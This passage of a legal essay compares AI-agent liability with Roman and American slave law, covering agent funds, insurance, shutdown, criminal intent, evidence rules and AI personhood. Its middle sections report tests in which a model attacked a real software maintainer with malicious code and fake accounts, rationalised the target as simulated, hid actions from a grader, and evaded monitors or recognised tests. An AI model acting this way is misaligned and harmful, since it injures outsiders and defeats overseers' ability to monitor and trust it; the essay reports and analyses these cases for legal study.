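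Strict liability would not always make deployers more careful. In the irrigation example, the farm would still not pay $600 a year for checks that saved it an expected $400, so the rule would only move the $40,000 loss from the neighbour to the farm. Justice Green of Tennessee thought a slave owner should pay something for the harm a slave did because the owner took the fruits of the slave's labour. Similar reasoning would also apply to the farm, which chose to use the agent and keeps what it saves by doing so, while the neighbour bears a risk of flooding and gets no benefit.

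## Should an AI agent have a fund of its own to pay for harm?

A company held liable for what its AI agent did may have no money to pay. Some writers who compare AI agents with Roman slaves propose that the owner set money aside before the agent starts work. The agent could spend this fund, called a digital peculium, but the owner would still own it. In *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, Takashi Izumo counts it as an advantage that lawmakers could allow such funds without making robots legal persons.

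### The taxi and the dented bumper

Izumo (2019), in *A Study on Digital Specific Property (Digital Peculium)*, imagines a self-driving taxi that drives itself to a garage when it detects a fault. Emily, who runs the garage, finds a dented bumper that would cost $1,000 to repair. The taxi can still drive, and its owner, James, may be planning to scrap it. If the taxi has no fund of its own, Emily has to ask James every time, which defeats the purpose of automating repairs.

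Suppose James has given the taxi a fund of $500. Emily holds her phone to the taxi, sees the balance and knows that she needs his permission. If she goes ahead without it, she generally cannot collect the $500 of the repair bill that the fund doesn't cover. If the fund is $10,000, James has to pay for the repair even if he would have refused it.

Izumo would lift the limit in some cases. If the engine has failed and James puts the repaired taxi back to work, he owes Emily the whole price because he has gained from the repair. He also stays liable for money that he withdraws between Emily's check and the payment, or that a thief takes through a security flaw he had ignored. Izumo would fix the amount when Emily is ready to take payment, so she can rely on the balance she sees. Roman judges, by contrast, measured a peculium only at judgment. In Scott's translation, Ulpian allows a claim even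 if the fund was empty when the lawsuit began, as long as it held something by judgment.

Katz designed his version for trading software. He proposed a public register that would show the owner's name, the size of the agent's fund and the claims that might still fall on it. In each deal, the two sides would agree on the largest possible loss, and the register would reserve that amount. If a fund of 100,000 had 70,000 reserved, the next customer would know that only 30,000 was free. An insurer or other institution would back the fund. It would presumably demand the full amount as a deposit at first, then accept an annual fee in place of part of the deposit once it understood the agent's risks.

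Owners who registered would have limited liability, except for fraud and for dangerous goods that killed or injured someone. Those who did not register would be strictly liable for everything their agents did.

Katz and Izumo wrote mainly about contracts. Pagallo suggested that an owner's liability for harm to strangers might also be limited to the value of the robot's fund plus any compulsory insurance. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares the digital peculium to an escrow account and says that agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance. However, requiring an owner to have 100,000 available does not by itself limit his liability to 100,000.

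### A cap, a minimum fund or insurance

Suppose an agent that runs a warehouse starts a fire that does 400,000 of damage to a neighbour's building. The agent's owner has put 100,000 into its fund and is legally liable for the fire. The table shows who pays under a cap on the owner's liability, a minimum fund with the owner fully liable for the rest, and compulsory insurance for losses above the fund, up to a total of 500,000.

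| Design | Fund pays | Insurer pays | Owner pays from other property | Neighbour still short |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Liability capped at the fund | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| Minimum fund, owner can pay the rest | 100,000 | 0 | 300,000 | 0 |
| Minimum fund, owner has only 50,000 left | 100,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| Compulsory insurance above the fund | 100,000 | 300,000 | 0 | 0 |

A liability insurer normally pays only what its customer owes. If the law requires proof of carelessness and the owner was careful, the neighbour gets nothing from the owner or the insurer. Compulsory insurance would therefore protect the neighbour from a careful owner's agent only if the owner were also strictly liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that insurance settles who pays, but lawmakers still have to decide who is responsible and why.

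The designs also affect how careful owners are. Suppose the fire has a 1 per cent chance each year, so the expected harm is 4,000 a year, and a safeguard costing 2,500 a year would prevent it. An owner whose liability is limited to the fund expects to lose only 1,000 a year, so he won't buy the safeguard. A fully liable owner who can pay for all the harm will buy it. A fully liable owner with only 50,000 outside the fund expects to lose 1,500 a year, so he won't buy it either.

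The insured owner expects to lose 1,000 from the fund, so he will buy the safeguard if it cuts his premium by more than 1,500. The safeguard saves the insurer an expected 3,000, so the insurer could afford such a cut, but it has to know that the safeguard is there and works. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance may otherwise make people careless. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to solve this problem by estimating an insurer's likely losses from how an agent behaves, where it works and what its customers stand to lose.

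### Problems with the Roman fund

The Roman cap on liability did not protect an owner who had put a slave in charge of a shop, and a bakery that gives an AI agent the job of buying its flour has done much the same thing. If the agent orders flour worth 20,000 and the bakery is liable only for the 5,000 in the agent's fund, the miller is worse off than a Roman grain seller who had dealt with an appointed manager and could claim the full price from the owner.

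Heine and Quintavalla suggest holding owners liable for the tasks their agents are supposed to perform, and perhaps shifting liability for other acts to the producer or programmer. They also think lawmakers could reasonably start with limited liability, so that owners can experiment without fear of bankruptcy, and add more elaborate rules later. That would encourage new uses of AI, but anyone who suffered a large loss in the early years would have to bear whatever part of it exceeded the limit.

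The peculium also worked badly when one slave both ran up debts and hurt people. Ulpian says that an owner who had paid damages for a slave's wrong could deduct them from the fund, but could deduct nothing if he had surrendered the slave. If the fund held 100 and the owner paid 70 in damages for an assault by the slave, only 30 would be left for a grain seller who was owed 60. A modern fund that covered both contracts and accidents would have the same problem, since paying for one fire could use up the money that suppliers were relying on. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring separate funds or by leaving accidents to insurance.

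A stronger reason to treat accidents separately is that Emily can check the taxi's balance and refuse the job, but a pedestrian can't check it before the taxi hits him. Katz's reservations don't help him either, because he and the taxi never agreed on a maximum loss. A cap is therefore much easier to defend for contracts than for harm to strangers.

The owner's right to be paid first is easier to fix. Izumo would not let owners lend money to their robots, so owners would have no loans to deduct. But an owner could still be paid first by billing the fund for computing power or a software licence, so it would be safer to pay all the owner's claims last.

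The other weakness appears when the owner goes bankrupt. Hansmann and colleagues read the uncertain evidence as showing that people who dealt with a slave had no better claim to the peculium than the owner's personal creditors. A modern scheme would need to pay the agent's creditors and victims before the owner's personal creditors, preferably by having a trustee or insurer hold the money. Katz's "ring-fenced" fund comes close to this. Limiting how much an owner could put into the fund would make it harder for an owner in financial trouble to hide wealth in it.

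### Too little money and too many copies

Izumo would normally give each machine a separate fund. If an owner expects to spend up to $1,000 repairing each of ten robots, he should not put $10,000 into a common fund that one robot could use up. Izumo also limits the digital peculium to physical units with clear boundaries, such as robots, vehicles and automated warehouses, because Roman slaves had bodies. He excludes software as such, which rules out most of today's AI agents.

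Software is harder to fit into the scheme because a company can run a thousand copies of one agent. If the copies share a fund of 100,000 and a common fault makes 20 of them do 50,000 of damage each, the fund would cover only a tenth of the million lost. Giving every copy its own 100,000 would tie up 100 million, most of which nobody would ever need. Insurance would normally be a cheaper way to share such a risk, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that insurers of digital risks face losses that occur together and have few past incidents to learn from.

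An owner can also use copies of an agent to escape a debt. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes agents that put up cryptocurrency as security for the harm they may do. Agents with a poor reputation must deposit more, but a new copy has no bad record. If a new deposit costs 10,000 and the old agent owes 400,000, its owner will abandon it and start again with a copy, unless he is liable for the rest of the debt.

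*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes tying each agent's identity to a human operator where there is one. Companies that supply the models could also refuse to serve agents without valid credentials. These measures would help, but it is simpler to make the owner liable for the debt, so that the owner gains nothing by switching to another copy of the agent. The required fund could also grow with the number of copies and the amount they can spend. If nobody can find an owner, the victim can recover only what the agent holds.

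*The Agent Economy* proposes starting with full liability for whoever created or operates the agent and moving gradually towards insurance and deposits. Heine and Quintavalla suggest the reverse, but starting with full liability is safer for victims while nobody knows how large a deposit should be.

### Registers, deposits and insurers

Several proposals from 2026 contain parts of such a scheme. Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. These agents would have to operate like fiduciaries, people legally bound to put a client's interests first. A registry would help a miller find out whose agent he was dealing with, as Katz wanted, but it would not by itself guarantee that the owner could pay.

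*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding an agent's fee in escrow until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the customer's funds, the company providing the agent must first put up security, and the customer can buy extra cover. The paper compares this to the performance bond that protects a builder's client if the builder does not finish the job.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that the provider keep a reserve. A program would pay a set amount from it after verifying that the agent misbehaved. One aim is to avoid slow and subjective human review. The paper also warns that an agent may alter the records of its actions, which would make a customer's claim hard to prove. Its examples of harm include a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database.

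Both schemes are designed mainly for users who chose to deal with the agent, not for strangers like the neighbour of the burned warehouse. *Verifiable Agent Insurance* predicts that providers will join because a guarantee would make customers trust them, but the providers of the most dangerous agents might stay out. A legislature that wanted to protect strangers would have to make the fund compulsory.

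Compulsory insurance works only if companies will sell it. If nobody would insure a certain kind of agent, a law requiring insurance would effectively ban it. *Acting with AI* reports that insurers have begun to offer policies specifically for AI. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, says the industry is pulling back and wants the government to help build a market. Insurers could be doing both, by selling a few special policies and excluding AI from ordinary ones.

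The Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay. Some of the proposals surveyed in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* would spread the cost through mutual pools, in which companies that use agents would cover one another's losses, or through public backstops, funded by taxpayers, including those who never use an agent. A similar choice arose over payments for executed slaves, which came from slave owners under the Code Noir and from the public treasury in Kentucky.

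### Could the owner hand over the agent?

Under a rule like noxal surrender, the owner of an AI agent would lose at most the cost of replacing the copy he gave up. Call the damages D and the replacement cost R:

owner's cost = the smaller of D and R

If the fire caused 400,000 in damage and another copy of the agent costs 20, the owner hands over a copy and loses 20. The neighbour receives a program she could have bought herself at that price.

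*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* draws an alternative from maritime law. When a ship causes harm and its owner is far away, a court can arrest the ship and, if the owner does not pay the claim, sell it to compensate the victim. This works because a ship is valuable and its owner cannot copy it. The paper suggests that courts could similarly seize an AI agent's operating capital or its registration, which would be its right to do business. A registration could be worth a great deal if the owner could not simply get another.

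A court could use that value to make the owner pay. Suppose it bars the warehouse company from using AI agents for a year but offers to lift the ban once the company pays the neighbour 400,000. The company will pay if the ban would cost it 600,000 in lost profits. But if it could hire people instead and lose only 50,000, it will accept the ban and the neighbour will get nothing. When a Roman owner didn't pay, the victim at least received the slave. A ban is therefore useful in addition to damages, but it is a poor replacement for them because the victim may go uncompensated.

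### Shutdown and recall

Shutting an agent down can prevent further harm. Pagallo quotes the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose list of possible measures includes modifying the agent, disconnecting it and deleting it without a backup. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds bank accounts that deactivate when they run out of money. Such an account would stop an agent from buying more flour that nobody would pay for, but not from causing other kinds of harm, such as starting a fire.

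A court would also have to decide which copies to shut down. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes one system in which similar agents that had not caused the harm could keep operating. That would be fair to separate individuals, but dangerous if the copies share the fault that caused the fire. The paper also describes a system in which later agents from the same line would face closer scrutiny. A product recall goes further, because the developer must repair or withdraw every affected copy, as a carmaker does when it finds faulty brakes.

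A recall can be expensive for customers whose own copies have done no harm, and dangerous if the agent directs payments or a supply chain. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares such an agent to a bank that is too big to fail. Deployers would need to arrange in advance a way to stop the agent safely. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that a responsible director could not approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority. If courts agree, a company that deploys an agent it cannot switch off may have to pay for the harm in full, because deploying it was careless.

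## Can an AI agent commit a crime or give evidence?

A court can order a company to withdraw a faulty AI agent without deciding whether the agent did anything wrong, but a criminal conviction usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a forbidden act. Depending on the offence, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intended the harm, knew what he was doing, or consciously took an unreasonable risk. One American computer crime, for example, requires knowingly transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage with it. Carelessness is enough for only a few offences.

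A program can carry out a forbidden act, but *Operational Agency* argues that a program cannot have a guilty mind because it is not conscious. The prosecutor in *United States v. Amy* only had to point out that Amy was a woman of sound mind. A cybersecurity test in 2026 showed how hard it is to decide whether an AI system has the state of mind that a crime requires.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models exercises in breaking into computer networks. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine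 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. In AISI's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the model's summary of its own earlier work, added facts suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that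 the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With sixteen, it still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because it gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but they found no equally bad arguments that the maintainer was real. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, even though human programmers use such assistants too.

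### Who had the guilty mind?

A human hacker who honestly thought his target was a mock-up would have a good defence to a crime that required him to know it was real. He would lose that defence if he suspected the target was real and deliberately avoided finding out. Lawyers call this wilful blindness and often treat it as knowledge. Mythos 5's one-sided arguments look rather like wilful blindness.

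The evidence is weaker than it would be against a person, though. The researchers questioned the model in some runs and let it carry on with the task in others, so a correct answer in one run does not prove what the model had taken into account in another. A jury would assume that a person who gives the right answer when asked had known it all along. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. In many runs where models attacked, the models never mentioned harm in their written reasoning.

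*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), by the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy, sets out three routes to a conviction. Under the first, someone who deliberately uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty of it, just as if he had sent a small child to steal. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic did that. Under the second, a programmer or user who did not intend the crime may still be guilty if it was a natural and probable consequence that he should have foreseen. AISI said the conduct was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate", according to Cyber Daily. It also admitted that it had mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. A tester who did the same now would find it much harder to say that he could not have foreseen the result, but he could be convicted for carelessness only if the offence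 covered it.

Hallevy's remaining option is to convict the AI system itself. He argues that a system can have knowledge if it takes in and processes facts, and intent if it pursues a goal. Mythos 5 might well be guilty on those definitions. But the AISI experiments do not settle whether anything in the model amounted to knowing that it was attacking a real person, and Hallevy settles this only by definition.

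Corporations show that the law can convict something without a mind of its own. The US Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in 1909, and courts usually attribute an employee's guilty mind to the company. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), think a legislature could in principle punish AI by similar means where no human is to blame. They advise against it because smaller changes would solve most of the problem, such as civil liability and new offences of negligently designing, testing or operating AI. They also worry that convicting machines would weaken the idea of guilt and encourage claims that machines have rights. The analogy with corporations is weakest where no human is to blame, because if no person had a guilty mind, there is none to attribute to the machine.

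Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin try to avoid the problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They propose judging an AI system's actions by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people who design and use it to those standards. Otherwise a company could lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a program. Mythos 5's actions clearly fall short of this standard, because no reasonable tester would have attacked the maintainer. The approach is well suited to damages, but it is much harder to accept as a reason to imprison a tester who was not personally at fault.

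*Operational Agency* looks for that personal fault by treating three features of an AI system as evidence about the people behind it. The system's pursuit of goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety design for the standard of care. A court would then map how each person and system had influenced the others. In the AISI test, the open internet connection and the missing safeguards are some evidence of how careful the testers were. The model's pursuit of its goal is poor evidence of what they intended, because they had asked it to take data from a simulated network and it targeted a real maintainer. The method therefore seems more useful for finding carelessness than intent.

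Without such a method, prosecutors may charge whoever was nearest. *Operational Agency* gives the example of an Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The charge had a basis, since federal investigators had found that she was distracted, but no criminal court examined how Uber had designed and supervised the system.

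On the published facts of the July test, nobody had the guilty mind that an intentional computer crime requires, unless one accepts Hallevy's definitions. By contrast, Southern courts could convict a slave, but the slave's victims usually had nobody to sue. The maintainer could at least try to sue AISI or Anthropic for carelessness.

### What would punishing an AI system achieve?

Punishment might deter an AI system if it took the likely penalty into account. AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often they would attack outsiders. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning mostly concerned practical obstacles, whereas later Anthropic models mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. A model that holds back because of practical obstacles might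 also hold back because of a penalty, if it expected to be caught.

But the result could be a model that behaves well only when observed. The attack rate fell from 60 per cent of runs to 0.3 per cent in a later version, Mythos 5.1, without a court punishing either version. The later Anthropic models also noticed far more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct rather than from recognising the test.

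Hallevy compares deleting an AI system to the death penalty. Deletion would incapacitate the system, but a company or regulator can delete it without a trial. AISI responded to the incident by tightening security and monitoring. These measures can also stop a model that has never done anything wrong.

A conviction would also condemn the attack publicly, which the maintainer might reasonably want. Abbott and Sarch count public condemnation as a possible benefit of punishing AI. But people normally condemn someone who can understand the blame, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5 can. If AISI or Anthropic was at fault, a court could recognise the wrong by ruling against that organisation, without letting the organisation blame its software.

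### Machine output in court

An AI agent may still be the best source of evidence about what happened. Suppose the miller sues the baker over the forty tonnes of flour. The bakery has a log of the messages its agent received and the order it placed. A second AI system has analysed past sales and concluded that the bakery could never have used that much. When someone asks the agent why it ordered the flour, it answers that the baker told it to prepare for a festival.

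In an American federal court, the side offering the log would first have to show that it was authentic, meaning that it really was the bakery's log. The standard is low, and a written certificate can be enough for computer-generated records, but an authentic log can still be wrong. If a human employee had made the remark about the festival outside court, the hearsay rule might have excluded it because nobody could cross-examine the employee. Furman explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that this rule probably does not apply to AI, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The agent's answer could therefore face fewer checks than the employee's remark.

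The sales analysis raises a different problem. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert who relied on it would have to convince the judge that the methods were reliable. That rule does not clearly apply if the miller submits the output alone, or calls a witness who ran the program but does not know how it works. The committee that Furman chairs drafted Rule 707 to apply the same reliability tests to output offered without an expert.

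Rule 707 is not in force. The committee published a draft in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. Some commentators thought there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft instead of advancing it. The new draft would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Law360's *Judiciary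 Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as slowly moving toward shelving their project on AI rules.

Even the revised draft might not cover the agent's remark about the festival. The draft applies only to output that would count as expert evidence from a human witness, and a person explaining why he placed an order is not giving an expert opinion. One lawyer argues in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that AI output is not testimony at all. That fairly describes its legal status, but jurors may still believe a fluent explanation. The draft's official note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

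### Can an AI system explain what it did?

Experiments support that warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions for two older models. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that a newer Anthropic model once worked out internally how to hide its actions from a grader but left this out of its written reasoning.

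In the AISI study, by contrast, Mythos 5 did write down reasons, but they were bad ones that happened to justify what it was doing. Such reasons can mislead a jury, and they can also mislead software that monitors a model. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

The wording of a question mattered too. Six models showed a gap between their answers and their conduct when AISI's researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm, but the gap was clear in only three when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Trajan had a similar concern when he told officials not to suggest a culprit's name to a slave under torture.

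AISI's researchers returned Mythos 5 to the same point in its work, changed one fact and watched what it did, which no court can do with a human witness. In the flour case, an expert could remove the baker's message about the festival and run the agent a hundred times. If it still ordered forty tonnes in most runs, the message was probably not the reason. Repeated runs are better evidence than the agent's explanation, though a model that recognises the experiment may behave differently. The runs require access to the same version of the model and a full record of the agent's inputs.

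### The owner's logs

Two of the grounds for excluding slaves' evidence, the oath and the master's influence, have rough counterparts for AI, though the racial ground has none. An agent cannot commit perjury, and a company could train it to give accounts that favour the company. These are reasons to test an agent's evidence, but they do not justify a total ban.

However, the victim can face much the same practical difficulty as the neighbour whose barn burned down, because the owner controls the best evidence. The maintainer in the July test could see some odd accounts and suspicious code, but the record of what the model had been doing was on AISI's systems.

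Even an owner who wants to find such records can miss them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after it began gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and noticed a set that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. An agreement with Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and staff. An ordinary victim would have no such agreement and might not know which company to ask.

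A victim who does know can sue and ask the court to make the company hand over its logs, an advantage the neighbour lacked. But the company may never have kept the logs, or may have deleted them in the ordinary course of business. In American federal courts, a judge can generally tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side.

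The revised Rule 707 would have judges consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes and whether the other side has access to the system. This would help a victim when a company offers its agent's output as evidence, but not when the company offers none. Legislators could require deployers to keep logs and let courts presume the disputed facts against those that do not. They could also adopt strict liability, which would make the logs less important because the victim would have less to prove, as with noxal surrender at Rome. The victim would still need a record showing whose agent caused the harm.

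## Should AI agents have legal duties or rights of their own?

No legal system yet holds an AI agent itself legally responsible for the harm it causes. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* reports that in 2025 the law classed AI systems as objects wherever lawmakers or judges had decided the question. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that a robot named Sophia was a citizen, but Chesterman regards this as a publicity stunt.

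In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for the most advanced robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Victims could then claim compensation from the robot when they could not trace the harm to any human's fault. A group of 285 politicians, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter in 2018, partly on the grounds that machines lack free will and self-awareness. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

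The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea again in July 2025, in a discussion paper, *AI and the Law*. The paper described legal personality as one possible answer to cases in which nobody is liable for what an AI system does, but made no recommendation.

Some American states, by contrast, have banned legal personhood for AI. Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". Utah's has a similar list and rules out both corporate and human kinds of personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, House Bill 469, would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from marrying, owning property or running companies. But a ban on personhood does not clearly prevent a state from imposing legal duties on AI agents, and some lawyers want states to do this.

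### Keeping AI as property

Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. Bryson and two lawyers, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, made a similar case in 2017. They worry mainly that companies would use artificial persons to escape liability. For example, if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing and so couldn't pay damages.

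Supporters of electronic personhood reply that companies are legal persons too, and that company law already limits what shareholders can lose. Chesterman answers that a company is a group of people whose decisions are usually traceable, and that courts can make the owners pay if they use it for fraud. He would rather require developers to keep AI systems traceable, supervise them strictly and set money aside for possible harm.

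A legislature could meet the objection that machines have no money to pay damages by requiring each artificial person to carry insurance and keeping the manufacturer liable as well. But personhood would then add very little, because a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car could already collect from the manufacturer and an insurer without suing the car itself.

Keeping AI as property protects victims only if the law makes some person or company pay for the harm AI causes. Most Southern courts usually refused to require such payment to people harmed by slaves. Chesterman's position therefore depends on the liability rules that go with it.

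### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. They are concerned with agents that can do computer tasks, and so could commit computer crimes, as well as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, explains their fear of "AI henchmen", agents that serve their users whether or not the law allows it. O'Keefe and colleagues would give agents duties about as broad as those of humans, and the law would require developers to design agents that obey those duties even when a user orders otherwise.

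The proposal gives the duty to the agent, even though the developer has to do the designing, because otherwise the agent would have no law to follow. A blog post by the same authors for LawAI, a research institute, points out that the law imposes duties only on persons, so telling an AI to follow the law is like telling a cow to follow it. The post would solve this by making AI agents "legal actors", which can owe duties but hold no rights. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) starts instead from how agents will behave. It imagines a founder who hires a team of AI agents instead of staff and leaves them unsupervised, and it argues that whatever the law calls these agents, their actions will in practice either comply with it or break it.

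A legislature could avoid the problem more simply by requiring developers to build agents that do nothing that would be illegal for a human. The duty would then stay with the company. But if agents had legal duties of their own, they could commit legal wrongs, and courts could then apply the rule of employers' vicarious liability to AI agents without stretching it.

John Howard, who defended Amy against the charge of robbing the mail, argued that someone without rights could not owe duties, so he would have rejected the idea of a legal actor with duties but no rights. A New York court used the converse argument in 2014, when it refused to treat a chimpanzee named Tommy as a legal person. According to Chesterman, the judges thought chimpanzees could not have rights because they cannot bear duties. Critics replied that babies have rights but no duties.

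Howard's argument fails logically. My duty not to break into your computer protects you, so the matching right is yours, and I can owe the duty without having any rights myself. His argument is much stronger as a complaint about fairness. Virginia gave Amy's labour to Samuel Hairston and gave her almost no protection, and the federal government then demanded that she obey its laws like anyone else. That was unfair to her because she was a person with a life of her own. The same complaint would apply to an AI agent only if things could go well or badly for it. If researchers ever establish that they can, an AI agent with legal duties and no rights will be in a position much like Amy's.

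Chief Justice Taney's difficulty with fining slaves, who had no money, also applies to AI agents. This is why so much of the proposal depends on good design.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* doubts that design can be relied on in this way. Ordinary software does what its programmers wrote, so they can sometimes make a forbidden act impossible. Developers cannot rule out an act in the same way for modern AI systems, because they train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour as rules. The British tests of Mythos 5 support this doubt, since the model could describe an attack as out of bounds and still carry it out. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses whether AI systems could accept the law as a standard for their own conduct, instead of merely avoiding penalties. Such an agent would presumably obey even when nobody was watching, but developers would need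 a way to tell it apart from one that obeys only when it expects disobedience to be caught.

An AI agent that obeyed every law might still cause harm. *Legal Alignment* points out that some acts are harmless when a human does them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, anyone may send a complaint to the town council, but an agent that sends a million in an afternoon might shut the office down without breaking any law.

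### Choosing powers one at a time

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can assign separately. The legal theorist Visa Kurki also describes personhood as a bundle, but the paper's version allows more variation in its contents than his. For example, lawmakers could let people sue an AI agent without letting it vote, and let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

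Some parts of the bundle are duties that others owe to the entity. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with human guardians, because the local Māori regard the river as an ancestor. In the paper's example, a family has talked for decades to an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. The family might want the AI to have a guardian, who must act for its benefit, instead of an owner, who may sell or delete it.

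Slave law is some evidence that this approach can work, because courts managed for centuries by deciding one question at a time. But if Higginbotham and Kopytoff are right that Virginia's judges mostly decided these questions to suit owners, it is also a warning about who gets to decide. Companies that sell AI agents will have good reason to ask that the agents be allowed to make contracts, and to resist the liability that should come with that power. A legislature that grants an agent a power should specify in the same statute who pays when the agent misuses it.

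### Two kinds of legal person

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* argues that lawmakers cannot keep mixing and matching. Its argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of legal person. A company is a *fictional* person, which the law creates for its own purposes and can change or dissolve. A human being is a *non-fictional* person, whom the law recognises rather than creates, usually by registering a birth. This recognition, which the paper calls *legal identity*, brings basic rights, such as freedom from slavery, that a government may not take back when they become inconvenient.

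The paper argues that company-style personhood would not lead to fuller legal personhood for AI, though some people see it as a cautious first step. In its example, a court can dissolve a grandfather's art supply business but cannot end his own legal personhood, and he can run the business only because he is already a person. If lawmakers set up a company for an AI system that was still property, the system would have no right to control the company. Company-style personhood works for the Whanganui River because nobody wants the river to be able to marry or run a business.

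The paper would therefore keep today's AI systems, including large language models, as property. For a small class of future systems with humanlike abilities, it tentatively favours legal identity, perhaps with an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate. It expects people to treat these systems as partners and colleagues, and argues that the law will contradict itself if it lets someone marry a thing that cannot consent or sign a contract. It does not assume that the systems would be conscious. Lawmakers would still have to decide which systems qualify and how to test them. The paper acknowledges that this is hard, but notes that the drafters of the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about who counted as a refugee and still produced a definition that has lasted.

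Slavery is the paper's main evidence against an in-between legal status. In the United States, a slave's status could depend on which state he was in, and free and slave states fought over whose law applied. The Supreme Court made this conflict worse in *Dred Scott*. The paper even says that the mixed status of slaves led to extreme incoherence "and ultimately war".

The point about borders is a good one, because a Utah court would have to treat a robot as a thing even if its owner had brought it from a state that recognised it as a person. But the Civil War was about slavery itself, and mixed legal status is not always a disaster. Children have basic rights but limited power to make contracts, and this causes no crisis because nobody owns them. The history counts strongly against owning something that also has basic rights. It is much less relevant to a program that can make contracts but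 has no other rights, which is closer to what *A Pragmatic View* describes.

### Something to lose

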